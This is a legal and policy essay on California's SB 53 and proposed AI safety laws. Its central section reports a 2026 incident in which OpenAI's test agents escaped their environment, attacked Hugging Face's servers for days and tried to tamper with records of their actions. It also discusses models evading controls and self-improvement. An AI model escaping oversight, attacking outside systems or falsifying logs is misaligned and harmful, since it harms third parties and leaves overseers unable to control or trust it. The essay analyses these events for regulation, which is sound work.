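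The Attorney General could answer that the penalty clause refers to the company's "own frontier AI framework" without separating required promises from optional ones, and that the statute requires courts to read it liberally. This argument is reasonable but probably the weaker one. Courts often read penalty clauses narrowly. The legislature also expressly allowed companies to publish a transparency report inside a larger document, so it knew that they mix required and voluntary material. It would be odd if everything else in that document became binding.

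Many promises, however, concern both a listed and an unlisted risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a "critical" level for AI self-improvement. A model can reach it by producing a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards. If OpenAI used this framework to comply with SB 53, reached the critical level and continued development, the Attorney General could argue that the promised halt was a safeguard against loss of control of the resulting models, which is a listed risk even though fast research is not.

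The same reasoning applies to some promises about concentration of power. A rule that no executive acting alone may alter a model's training protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, which every framework must cover. The rule would be enforceable even if the company adopted it to prevent a coup. A promise about voter manipulation is not connected to a topic that frameworks must cover unless the company makes the connection, for example by explaining that a manipulative model could persuade the company's own engineers to disable the model's monitoring.

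Even promises about listed risks can be hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI wrote the disputed clause itself, and a company that words its framework vaguely has more room to defend itself.

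If courts enforced every extra promise, companies would have a reason to make fewer of them or to move them into a separate voluntary document. Anthropic already keeps voluntary promises in a separate document, whatever its reasons. A company that uses a voluntary promise to reassure customers and then breaks it may still be liable under general consumer law. SB 53 leaves such laws in place, and California relied on one against OpenAI in November.

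### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its unreleased experimental models had broken out of their testing environment and accessed Hugging Face's servers. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* quotes the company calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

The fullest official account is the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit. It alleges that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had missed or ignored signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

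The complaint gives the state's side, and no court has tested it. But the main facts are not in doubt, and they fit two of the behaviours listed in the law. The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. A regulator looking only at that list would have expected SB 53 to apply.

The duty to report depends instead on the four kinds of critical safety incident. Applied to the known facts, they give these results:

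| Kind of critical safety incident | What happened in July | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, causing death or bodily injury | No reported injuries | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | An autonomous cyberattack, but no known mass casualties or property losses above $1 billion | Probably not |
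| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported injuries | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents escaped and tried to tamper with records of what they had done | Arguable |

Pho reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that the state considered the hack below SB 53's reporting threshold. This is plainly right for the first and third kinds of incident, which both require someone to be hurt.

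The second kind is slightly more open to interpretation, because the statute refers to "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" without repeating that the harm must exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that the risk of an autonomous cyberattack materialised in July, and that Hugging Face suffered some harm from it. But a risk normally materialises when the feared event happens, and the definition describes a risk of mass casualties or enormous property damage, neither of which occurred.

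#### Was the deception clause met?

The fourth kind offers a much better argument, because it does not require any injury. It has several conditions:

- **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer.** Leaving a test environment is not in itself deceptive. Tampering with records is, if the aim was to mislead OpenAI. Chan and colleagues describe attempted tampering, which supports this condition, although agents that hid their tracks only from Hugging Face would not meet it.
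- **It did so to subvert controls or monitoring.** An agent that falsified logs so that it could go on working outside its test environment would meet this condition. If OpenAI simply was not watching, there was less monitoring to subvert.
- **It did so outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour.** The models were under test, but that doesn't settle the question. A test of hacking skill is not designed to find out whether a model will deceive its developer, so OpenAI could not rely on this exception merely because the agents were supposed to be hacking something.
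- **The deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.** The agents showed that they could attack a real company for days without supervision. OpenAI could answer that it already knew its models were skilled hackers, so that the incident demonstrated a known risk and not an increased one.

The state alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. That allegation could help OpenAI argue that the last condition was not met, because the more it knew beforehand, the more easily it can say that July's events did not *increase* its estimate of the risk. A better reading would compare the risk with what it would have been without the deception. On that reading, deception that lets hundreds of agents attack an outside company is strong evidence of increased risk, and the incident was probably reportable if the agents meant to mislead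 OpenAI.

A report might not have given California much information. The state's form is only required to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use. OpenAI's voluntary disclosure already contained most of that. But OpenAI could choose whether and when to disclose, whereas it would have had to report a reportable incident within 15 days.

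Hugging Face could have reported the incident to the state, because SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional. Hugging Face's report would have faced the same obstacle as the developer's, because public reports are limited to the same four kinds of incident.

#### Would the earlier bills have required a report?

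According to Pho, Senator Scott Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. The bill's text supports him on this point, because it would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm by "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user." Developers would have had to report this even if nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one. New York's original RAISE Act had a similar provision, which the March 2026 rewrite removed.

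OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, but it would have had to argue that an uncontrolled attack on another company was no evidence of greater danger, which is hard to defend.

### More incidents, and a lawsuit under older laws

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, and Constantin reports that none of them triggered SB 53. By November, the Governor of California was referring to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models had escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The public learned of these three companies' breakouts because the companies chose to reveal them, and other developers might not do the same.

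California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that OpenAI officials allegedly told Bonta's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages instead of a full account.

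If that number is right, the reporting rules miss many incidents. A developer can lose control of its models 80 times without having to report any of the incidents, as long as nobody is hurt and the deception clause does not apply. Some of the 80 may have been trivial, such as an agent opening a web page it was not supposed to visit, but the state cannot easily tell which were serious because the law left that judgement to the company.

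The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, and neither claim depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. Even though the break-in injured no one, the state can object under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments and did not provide them. A similar claim could in principle cover a false promise about manipulation or secret loyalties.

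But the older law is a clumsy substitute for SB 53, because the state can use it only after the event and must first discover the facts. Its civil penalties are also small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement, or each person who received one, as a separate violation. Bonta is also seeking an injunction, which might matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

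According to Smalley, OpenAI replied that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. The company says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Its complaint has some merit. A company that is sued over an incident it disclosed voluntarily may regret having been open, and its competitors may disclose less as a result. A clear duty to report would reduce this problem, because companies would no longer attract attention simply by disclosing more than their rivals.

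### Proposals to widen the reporting rules

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also links the request to the Hugging Face attack. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

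Extending the law to models in training would not by itself have made the July attack reportable, because SB 53 already covers risks from developing and using unreleased models, and its definition of a critical safety incident has no exception for them. The attack was excluded because nobody was injured and there was doubt about the deception clause. The more important part of OpenAI's proposal is therefore its definition of a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover a break-in even if nobody was hurt.

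Newsom went further in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September. The order cites agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products. It told the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend, by 16 November, whether to amend the law in at least four ways:

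- place independent verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories to carry out periodic audits;
- have independent experts verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file;
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, and check regularly that it works;
- widen the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", specifically those that large developers had recently reported.

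OpenAI's wording and the order's would produce different results for incidents less dramatic than the July attack:

| Event, with nobody hurt | SB 53 now | OpenAI's proposal | Executive Order N-9-26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another company and read private data | Only if the deception clause applies | Yes | Yes |
| Agents reach the internet but do not threaten anyone's security or private data | Only if the deception clause applies | Probably not | Probably, as a loss of control |
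| An agent secretly sabotages its own developer's research | Only if the deception clause applies | No, since it affects no third party | Depends on the final definition |

The third event matters most for automated AI research. OpenAI's definition focuses on harm to outsiders, so it would not cover an agent that corrupts its successor's training until the successor threatened an outsider. Loss-of-control incidents could include that sabotage, but only if lawmakers define control broadly enough to cover an agent's actions inside the company.

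The recommendations became public on 18 November, two days after the order's deadline. The Governor of California names Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich as outside experts who advised on them. The recommendations include state standards, compulsory testing, an emergency shutdown power, wider incident reporting and verified plans for containing models.

The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which was not among the order's four topics. The governor's office defines recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input. SB 53 does not mention automated AI research, but California's government now proposes to restrict it directly. The announced proposals do not single out manipulation, concentration of power or gradual disempowerment in the same way.

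None of this changes companies' duties yet. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January 2027, has promised to act quickly on legislation after taking office, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Independent checking will take longer. The executive order gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations to apply, and until 1 December 2027 to start the related work on AI auditors. If agents improve as quickly in 2027 as they did in 2026, the first approved organisations will be examining much more capable systems than those that attacked Hugging Face.

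### The summaries that only the state can read

The law provides information about unreleased models mainly through developers' confidential summaries of risks from internal use. A large developer that has assessed these risks every quarter and followed the default schedule since January will have sent three summaries by the beginning of October 2026. Companies may use other schedules, so it is hard for outsiders to estimate even how many summaries have been sent.

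OpenAI's summary covering July to September would be the natural place to describe what the Hugging Face attack revealed about the company's internal models. It could be more useful than an incident report, because OpenAI could use it to explain how it had changed its estimate of the risk. But SB 53 sets no minimum length or level of detail, so OpenAI could also write only a few reassuring paragraphs.

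Attorney General Bonta may not have seen the summaries, because SB 53 does not expressly let the Office of Emergency Services share them. This may be partly why he had to subpoena information about OpenAI's internal testing, although an investigator would probably have wanted more than a summary anyway.

The state's first yearly report on critical safety incidents is due in January. If the state applies its view of the July attack consistently, the report will omit the Hugging Face break-in and any of the other alleged losses of control that injured no one and involved no qualifying deception.

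Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that how well SB 53 works will depend partly on how incident information is sorted. The state has begun to recruit people who have studied the problem, including their co-author Michael Chen, who now works at the Office of Emergency Services. But staff can only sort the information they receive. In 2026, the evidence that led California's government to propose stricter rules came largely from the victim of an attack, the developers' voluntary disclosures and the Attorney General's investigation.

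## Could the law cover these risks, and should it?

Legislators could extend SB 53 and the RAISE Act to all four risks, but they would need more than one amendment. Adding manipulation to the list of behaviours, for example, would not cover automated AI research. The arguments for a short list were good in 2025, but they are now much weaker for automated AI research, which companies have begun to measure and several bills would restrict. They remain stronger for the other three risks.

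### Naming more risks

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has a longer list. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four named risks from their most capable models. Three of them, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, resemble those on the American list. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

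Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include threats to democratic processes and concentration of power. Its description of loss of control mentions models that create or improve AI systems on their own, so it treats automated research as a possible source of that risk. The Code does not name gradual disempowerment, though a company could identify it as a risk to society as a whole.

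The Code can include these harms because EU law has no casualty threshold. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's foreseeable effects on fundamental rights and society, so a stolen election fits the definition even if nobody is hurt. But without a numerical threshold, the standard is vague about how much harm qualifies. Outside the four named risks, each company also largely decides for itself which possibilities need a full assessment, so every signatory could conclude that its own model does not concentrate power. The Code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

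California's legislature could add manipulation as an eleventh topic that every large developer's framework must address, whether or not it could cause deaths. It would not have to adopt the EU's definition. Developers would then have to explain how they test for manipulation, and would risk a penalty if they did not follow their own procedures. Incident reports and most of the whistleblower protection would still depend on catastrophic risk, so the legislature would have to amend those sections separately to cover manipulation. It would also have to word the new topic carefully to survive a free-speech challenge.

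Anthropic's draft federal bill covers fewer risks than an earlier essay by its CEO, Dario Amodei. In June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called for mandatory federal testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research and development. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damages from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft omits automated research, and the word "imminent" would make slow harms even harder to include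 than they are under SB 53. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

### Restricting self-improving AI

A law can also restrict an activity whether or not it causes harm. This approach suits automated AI research, which does not in itself injure anyone.

Some of the federal proposals include bans. In September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned to introduce a Human Control Over AI Act (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*). It would ban recursive self-improvement and prohibit models from changing their own basic goals or the controls that confine them and shut them down. These bans would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved. The agency would license the training and deployment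 of models and place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. Employees who disabled safeguards or logging would face criminal penalties, which could also deter an executive's accomplices from hiding a model's secret loyalty.

On 23 September, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders had unveiled legislation to permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have described their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as a way "to stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Their description expresses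 concern about both who owns the machines and whether anyone can control them. A ban on superintelligence would not prevent a coup that used less capable AI.

On 7 December, a California state senator introduced a package of bills that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and ensure that companies have emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Three days earlier, Senator Josh Becker's office had announced legislation to ensure that safety keeps pace with "rapidly escalating AI capabilities" (*Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*).

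#### What would a ban prohibit?

Any ban on self-improvement would have to define it, and people who use the term disagree on what it means. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban would apply to a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training pipeline, or only to one whose agent also runs experiments and selects the best results. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) applies the term to any case where AI accelerates AI development, and reported early signs of this in June. A ban using that definition would prohibit much of what the leading companies do every day.

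Singer, Ziosi and colleagues use a narrower definition that covers only full automation. A ban based on it would probably prohibit nothing that companies had said they were doing in 2026. A company could also easily avoid the ban by having one employee approve 200 experiments a day and arguing that its research was not fully automated.

#### Speed limits

A limit on the speed of AI progress avoids some of this difficulty, because a regulator does not have to decide when self-improvement begins. The best-developed version is in the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined in November and have since released as a discussion draft. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or limit the inputs to their development. CAISI could also require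 "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Unlike SB 53, these powers would cover obedient agents that make research ten times as fast.

Amodei also supports a speed limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes legal limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, although he considers a complete pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

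A limit on capabilities requires tests that developers cannot manipulate, because a developer near the limit would have an incentive to score low. A limit on computing power is easier to check, but it becomes looser as algorithms improve. If efficiency keeps doubling every nine months, a company can do four times as much with the same computing power after 18 months.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take eighteen months to come into effect. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, they would apply from December 2028, nine months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency power to halt dangerous models, but a steady acceleration may never look like an emergency.

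### Reporting the pace of research automation

A duty to report would be a smaller change than a ban, and it would fit SB 53's existing design. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a federal bill, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems autonomously research and develop later models. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The other federal proposals would instead require companies to make quarterly disclosures and to file incident reports about models that can speed up AI research.

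The main difficulty is choosing what to report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), analysing OpenAI's June proposal, points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. For example, Anthropic has published the share of its research that Claude leads, while OpenAI has published the days of agent effort it gets for each day of human labour. Nobody can convert one figure into the other, so a regulator who had both would not know which company had automated more.

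A legislature doesn't have to settle what self-improvement is before it collects useful numbers. It could require every large developer to report, for example:

- the share of accepted code changes that a person had read;
- the share of research computing power that agents used without a person approving each experiment;
- the results of a standard set of research tasks, run on the company's best internal model;
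- the time between the completion of one leading model and the next.

None of these figures would be enough alone. A company could report that people had read every code change when they had only glanced at them. But by looking at the figures together, officials would know if a company was reviewing a smaller share of its code while shortening the time between models. Developers could add the figures to the confidential summaries they already send each quarter, so the legislature would not have to amend the definition of catastrophic risk.

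Usage reports could do something similar for gradual disempowerment, and standard tests could do it for manipulation. Concentration of power is harder to cover this way. A company can report who has permission to change a model's training, but an executive who planned to misuse that permission would leave the plan out of the report.

### Adding up harm from separate incidents

American law already adds up harm across incidents in other industries. Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000 after a series of fatal tyre failures. Under the rules that followed, vehicle manufacturers regularly give the federal safety regulator counts of deaths, injuries and property damage claims that may involve a defect. The regulator can then notice that many crashes have the same cause, even if no single crash kills 50 people.

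The legislature could apply the same principle in SB 53 by restoring the July 2025 wording, which covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident. Under that wording, an unsupervised model that stole $2,000 from each of 600,000 people over a year would meet the definition, because the losses would total $1.2 billion.

This change would do little else for the omitted risks, which would still lack a listed behaviour, a harm that counts, or both.

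Adding up harm across incidents can also make ordinary accidents count as a catastrophe. If a billion people use a model and it contributes to a serious injury for one user in ten million each year, 100 people are injured annually, which is twice the casualty threshold, although the risk to each user is tiny. The list of behaviours would exclude most such cases, but a legislature that both lengthened the list and removed the single-incident condition would need another limit. The law could count only harms that share a cause, such as one model's repeated conduct within 12 months.

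The table compares how far each approach would extend to the four risks if a legislature adopted it alone:

| Approach | Large-scale manipulation | Concentration of power | Gradual disempowerment | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A longer list, as in the EU | Yes, by name | If the company identifies it as a risk | If the company identifies it as a risk | Partly, as a source of lost control |
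| A ban or speed limit on self-improving AI | No | Only by limiting a company's lead | Only by slowing the replacement of workers | Yes |
| Reports on research automation | No | May reveal a growing lead | No, unless they include usage by customers | Yes, but does not restrict it |
| Adding up harm across incidents | Fraud and extortion by unsupervised models | No | No | No |

### Who can change the list now

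No official in either state can add a risk to the definition. The yearly review by California's Department of Technology covers only which models and developers are in scope, and its recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them. The governor can order studies and propose amendments, as Newsom has done, but cannot change the law alone.

New York's office in the Department of Financial Services has more discretion, since it can recommend amendments in its yearly report and consider additional reporting requirements. A rule requiring figures on research automation would be easiest to defend if the office tied it to a listed danger, such as research agents evading their developer's control. A rule about voter manipulation would be much riskier legally. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking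 because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A developer could make the same argument if the office tried to expand a list the legislature had deliberately kept short.

Other states can write their own definitions. Illinois lawmakers passed Senate Bill 315, on transparency and accountability for the largest AI models, in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call Illinois's law a similar framework inspired by SB 53. John Bailey's comparison for the American Enterprise Institute groups it with the Californian and New York laws because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Their lists of risks may still differ, so a developer that complies with SB 53 cannot assume it has assessed every risk Illinois covers.

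Congress could replace the states' lists or add to them. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, had a narrow review much like California's. The Cato Institute explains that CAISI would suggest updates to the definitions of "frontier developer", "frontier model" and "large developer", although it would also identify gaps in its own legal authority. The newer bills leave more room for state law. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would not override stronger state laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would override some state AI laws.

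Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will soon be able to vote on these bills, because San Francisco elected him to Congress in November. He opposes broad federal preemption and said of recursive self-improvement, "We need to slow this down" (Newsroom America, *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push*, 2026). Lotz reported in December that he was still making this case (*Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*, 2026).

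As a modest fix, California could add "catastrophic risk" to the definitions that the Department of Technology reviews each year. This would not require deciding whether any particular risk belongs on the list of harms in that definition. The legislature expected the computing threshold to become outdated, and a list based on evidence from 2025 can become outdated too.

### The case for a short list

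A short list of harms is easier to enforce. A court can count casualties and estimate the value of destroyed property. A developer can test whether its model helps a novice make a nerve agent, and an outside expert can repeat the test. Concentration of power and gradual disempowerment have no comparable test. If the law required developers to assess them, many would probably publish a few carefully worded paragraphs that nobody could check.

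Vague duties also give officials more discretion. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports giving the government power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Anthropic sells AI, so it has an obvious interest in making that warning, but the warning is fair because officials could use a vague duty to punish a company that refuses their demands.

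The political argument was persuasive when the legislature passed SB 53. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year before, and the legislature weakened even the narrower bill after lobbying by the technology industry, as Winshell describes in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). In an essay on this period, Amodei wrote that transparency laws and similar measures were not enough but had felt like all that was possible. A bill that also covered elections and corporate power would have drawn more opposition, and California might have ended up with no law.

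This argument is much weaker now. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that alarm over rogue AI led the governor to revive parts of the bill he had vetoed, including a "kill switch". Three serious federal bills, one with a Republican sponsor, would let the government block dangerous models. Legislators could probably pass a longer list in 2027 than in 2025, at least for automated research.

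Uniform rules also have some value. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington research centre, finds that American state bills and foreign rules repeatedly require a safety framework, public disclosure of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. A developer can reuse much of its work if each government asks about the same dangers. Ten different lists would cost more without necessarily making anyone safer. But the EU already requires companies that signed the Code to assess manipulation, so adding that category in California would bring the rules closer together for them.

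#### Can other laws do the job?

Advocates of a short list can also point to laws on particular uses of AI. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes several that California's legislature passed in 2026. One of them, the No Robo Bosses Act, would forbid employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss a worker. Employers that relied mainly on such a system would need a person to corroborate its output. The bill would also stop employers from using these systems to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then punishing them for it.

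This is a more precise way to protect human judgement at work than adding "gradual disempowerment" to SB 53. An employer knows whom it has dismissed and why, while the model's developer usually does not. The bill would apply when a machine decides to dismiss a clerk, but the disempowerment argument is mainly about managers deciding to replace clerks with machines, which the bill would not cover. Laws on particular uses also cannot cover research inside an AI company, where the developer uses its own model and no consumer, voter or patient is involved.

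### The case against a short list

The omitted risks may be larger than the listed ones. A cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property is a disaster, but most societies can recover from one. People may never be able to reverse a successful coup or regain influence they have lost. Automated research could also bring on several other dangers before anyone is ready for them. This comparison is rough because nobody has good probabilities for these outcomes, but it is enough to show that a risk SB 53 leaves out isn't necessarily minor.

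SB 53 mostly generates evidence about risks already on its list, which further weakens the argument from scarce evidence. It also limits the law's use as a source of evidence for later rules, which is how Singer, Ziosi and colleagues present it. If legislators wait for proof before adding manipulation but don't require developers to test for it, the proof must come from universities and from companies that volunteer.

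By contrast, the legislature listed loss of control when the evidence came mainly from tests. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues observe that risks once considered hypothetical have since become documented concerns, including models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Because the risk was listed early, companies had to have a written procedure for such dangers before the Hugging Face attack, although the listing did not make OpenAI report the attack.

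Requiring an assessment also burdens developers much less than banning an activity. A large developer that already tests its models for months could add a manipulation test and a review of who can alter training. If the results proved useless, the legislature could repeal the requirement. The case for listing a risk in the law is therefore strongest where a reasonable test exists, as it does for automated research and partly for manipulation. For concentration of power, a legislature would do better to require specific safeguards, such as records of every change to a model's training, than a general discussion of the risk. For gradual disempowerment, a duty on developers could do little, since AI users have most of the relevant information.

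### Does naming these risks attract the wrong attention?

Some risks become more dangerous when governments hear about them. If legislators announce that the first company to automate AI research could gain a decisive lead, a rival government may conclude that it must get there first. A law about nerve agents and cyberattacks avoids this problem because legislators can support it to prevent deaths, without believing or saying that advanced AI offers a strategic advantage.

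OpenAI's June proposal gives some support to this worry. It opens by claiming that countries which successfully harness AI "will shape the scientific, economic, and geopolitical trajectory of the 21st century", and it mentions recursive self-improvement in the same paragraph. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that this emphasis moves AI policy away from consumer protection and competition and towards national security, where the leading companies become "indispensable partners rather than regulated parties". A company that a government considers essential to winning an AI race is in a good position to resist limits on how fast it develops AI.

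Warnings can serve a similar purpose, intentionally or not, since a company that describes its product as almost too powerful is also advertising it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that some critics doubted Anthropic's statement that AI might soon design its own successors. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues instead that the company had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling the technology.

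But a list of concrete harms can hide the stakes. A legislator who thinks SB 53 is about preventing a $1 billion accident may find a $1 million penalty and a quarterly summary reasonable, though these measures look feeble if the danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Licensing, embedded auditors and speed limits are expensive, and legislators will rarely vote for them without hearing what they are meant to prevent. The sponsors of the strongest federal bills have mostly been explicit about the danger. Khanna, for example, told CNBC that there was "a civilizational extinction risk".

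According to Capitol Releases, Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws sent a letter asking the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which third parties would verify. They want companies to act now instead of racing while governments catch up. Their letter treats speed itself as the danger, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not.

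Leaving automated AI research out of legislation would have kept more from foreign governments in 2023 than it does now. OpenAI has since published a target date for its automated researcher, Anthropic has published how much of its research Claude leads, and the White House has an Accord on Super Intelligence. A foreign government would learn almost nothing new from a Californian statute that mentioned the subject. Legislators can still avoid adding to the race by describing the subject as a question of oversight and keeping technical details confidential. For example, they could require every large developer to report how much of its agents' work people check, without suggesting that automated AI research is worth racing for.

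Voluntary publication does not make such a rule unnecessary, because the companies choose which figures to release, when to release them and how to calculate them. A company can also stop publishing once its figures become embarrassing or valuable to a competitor, and SB 53 would not require it to explain why.
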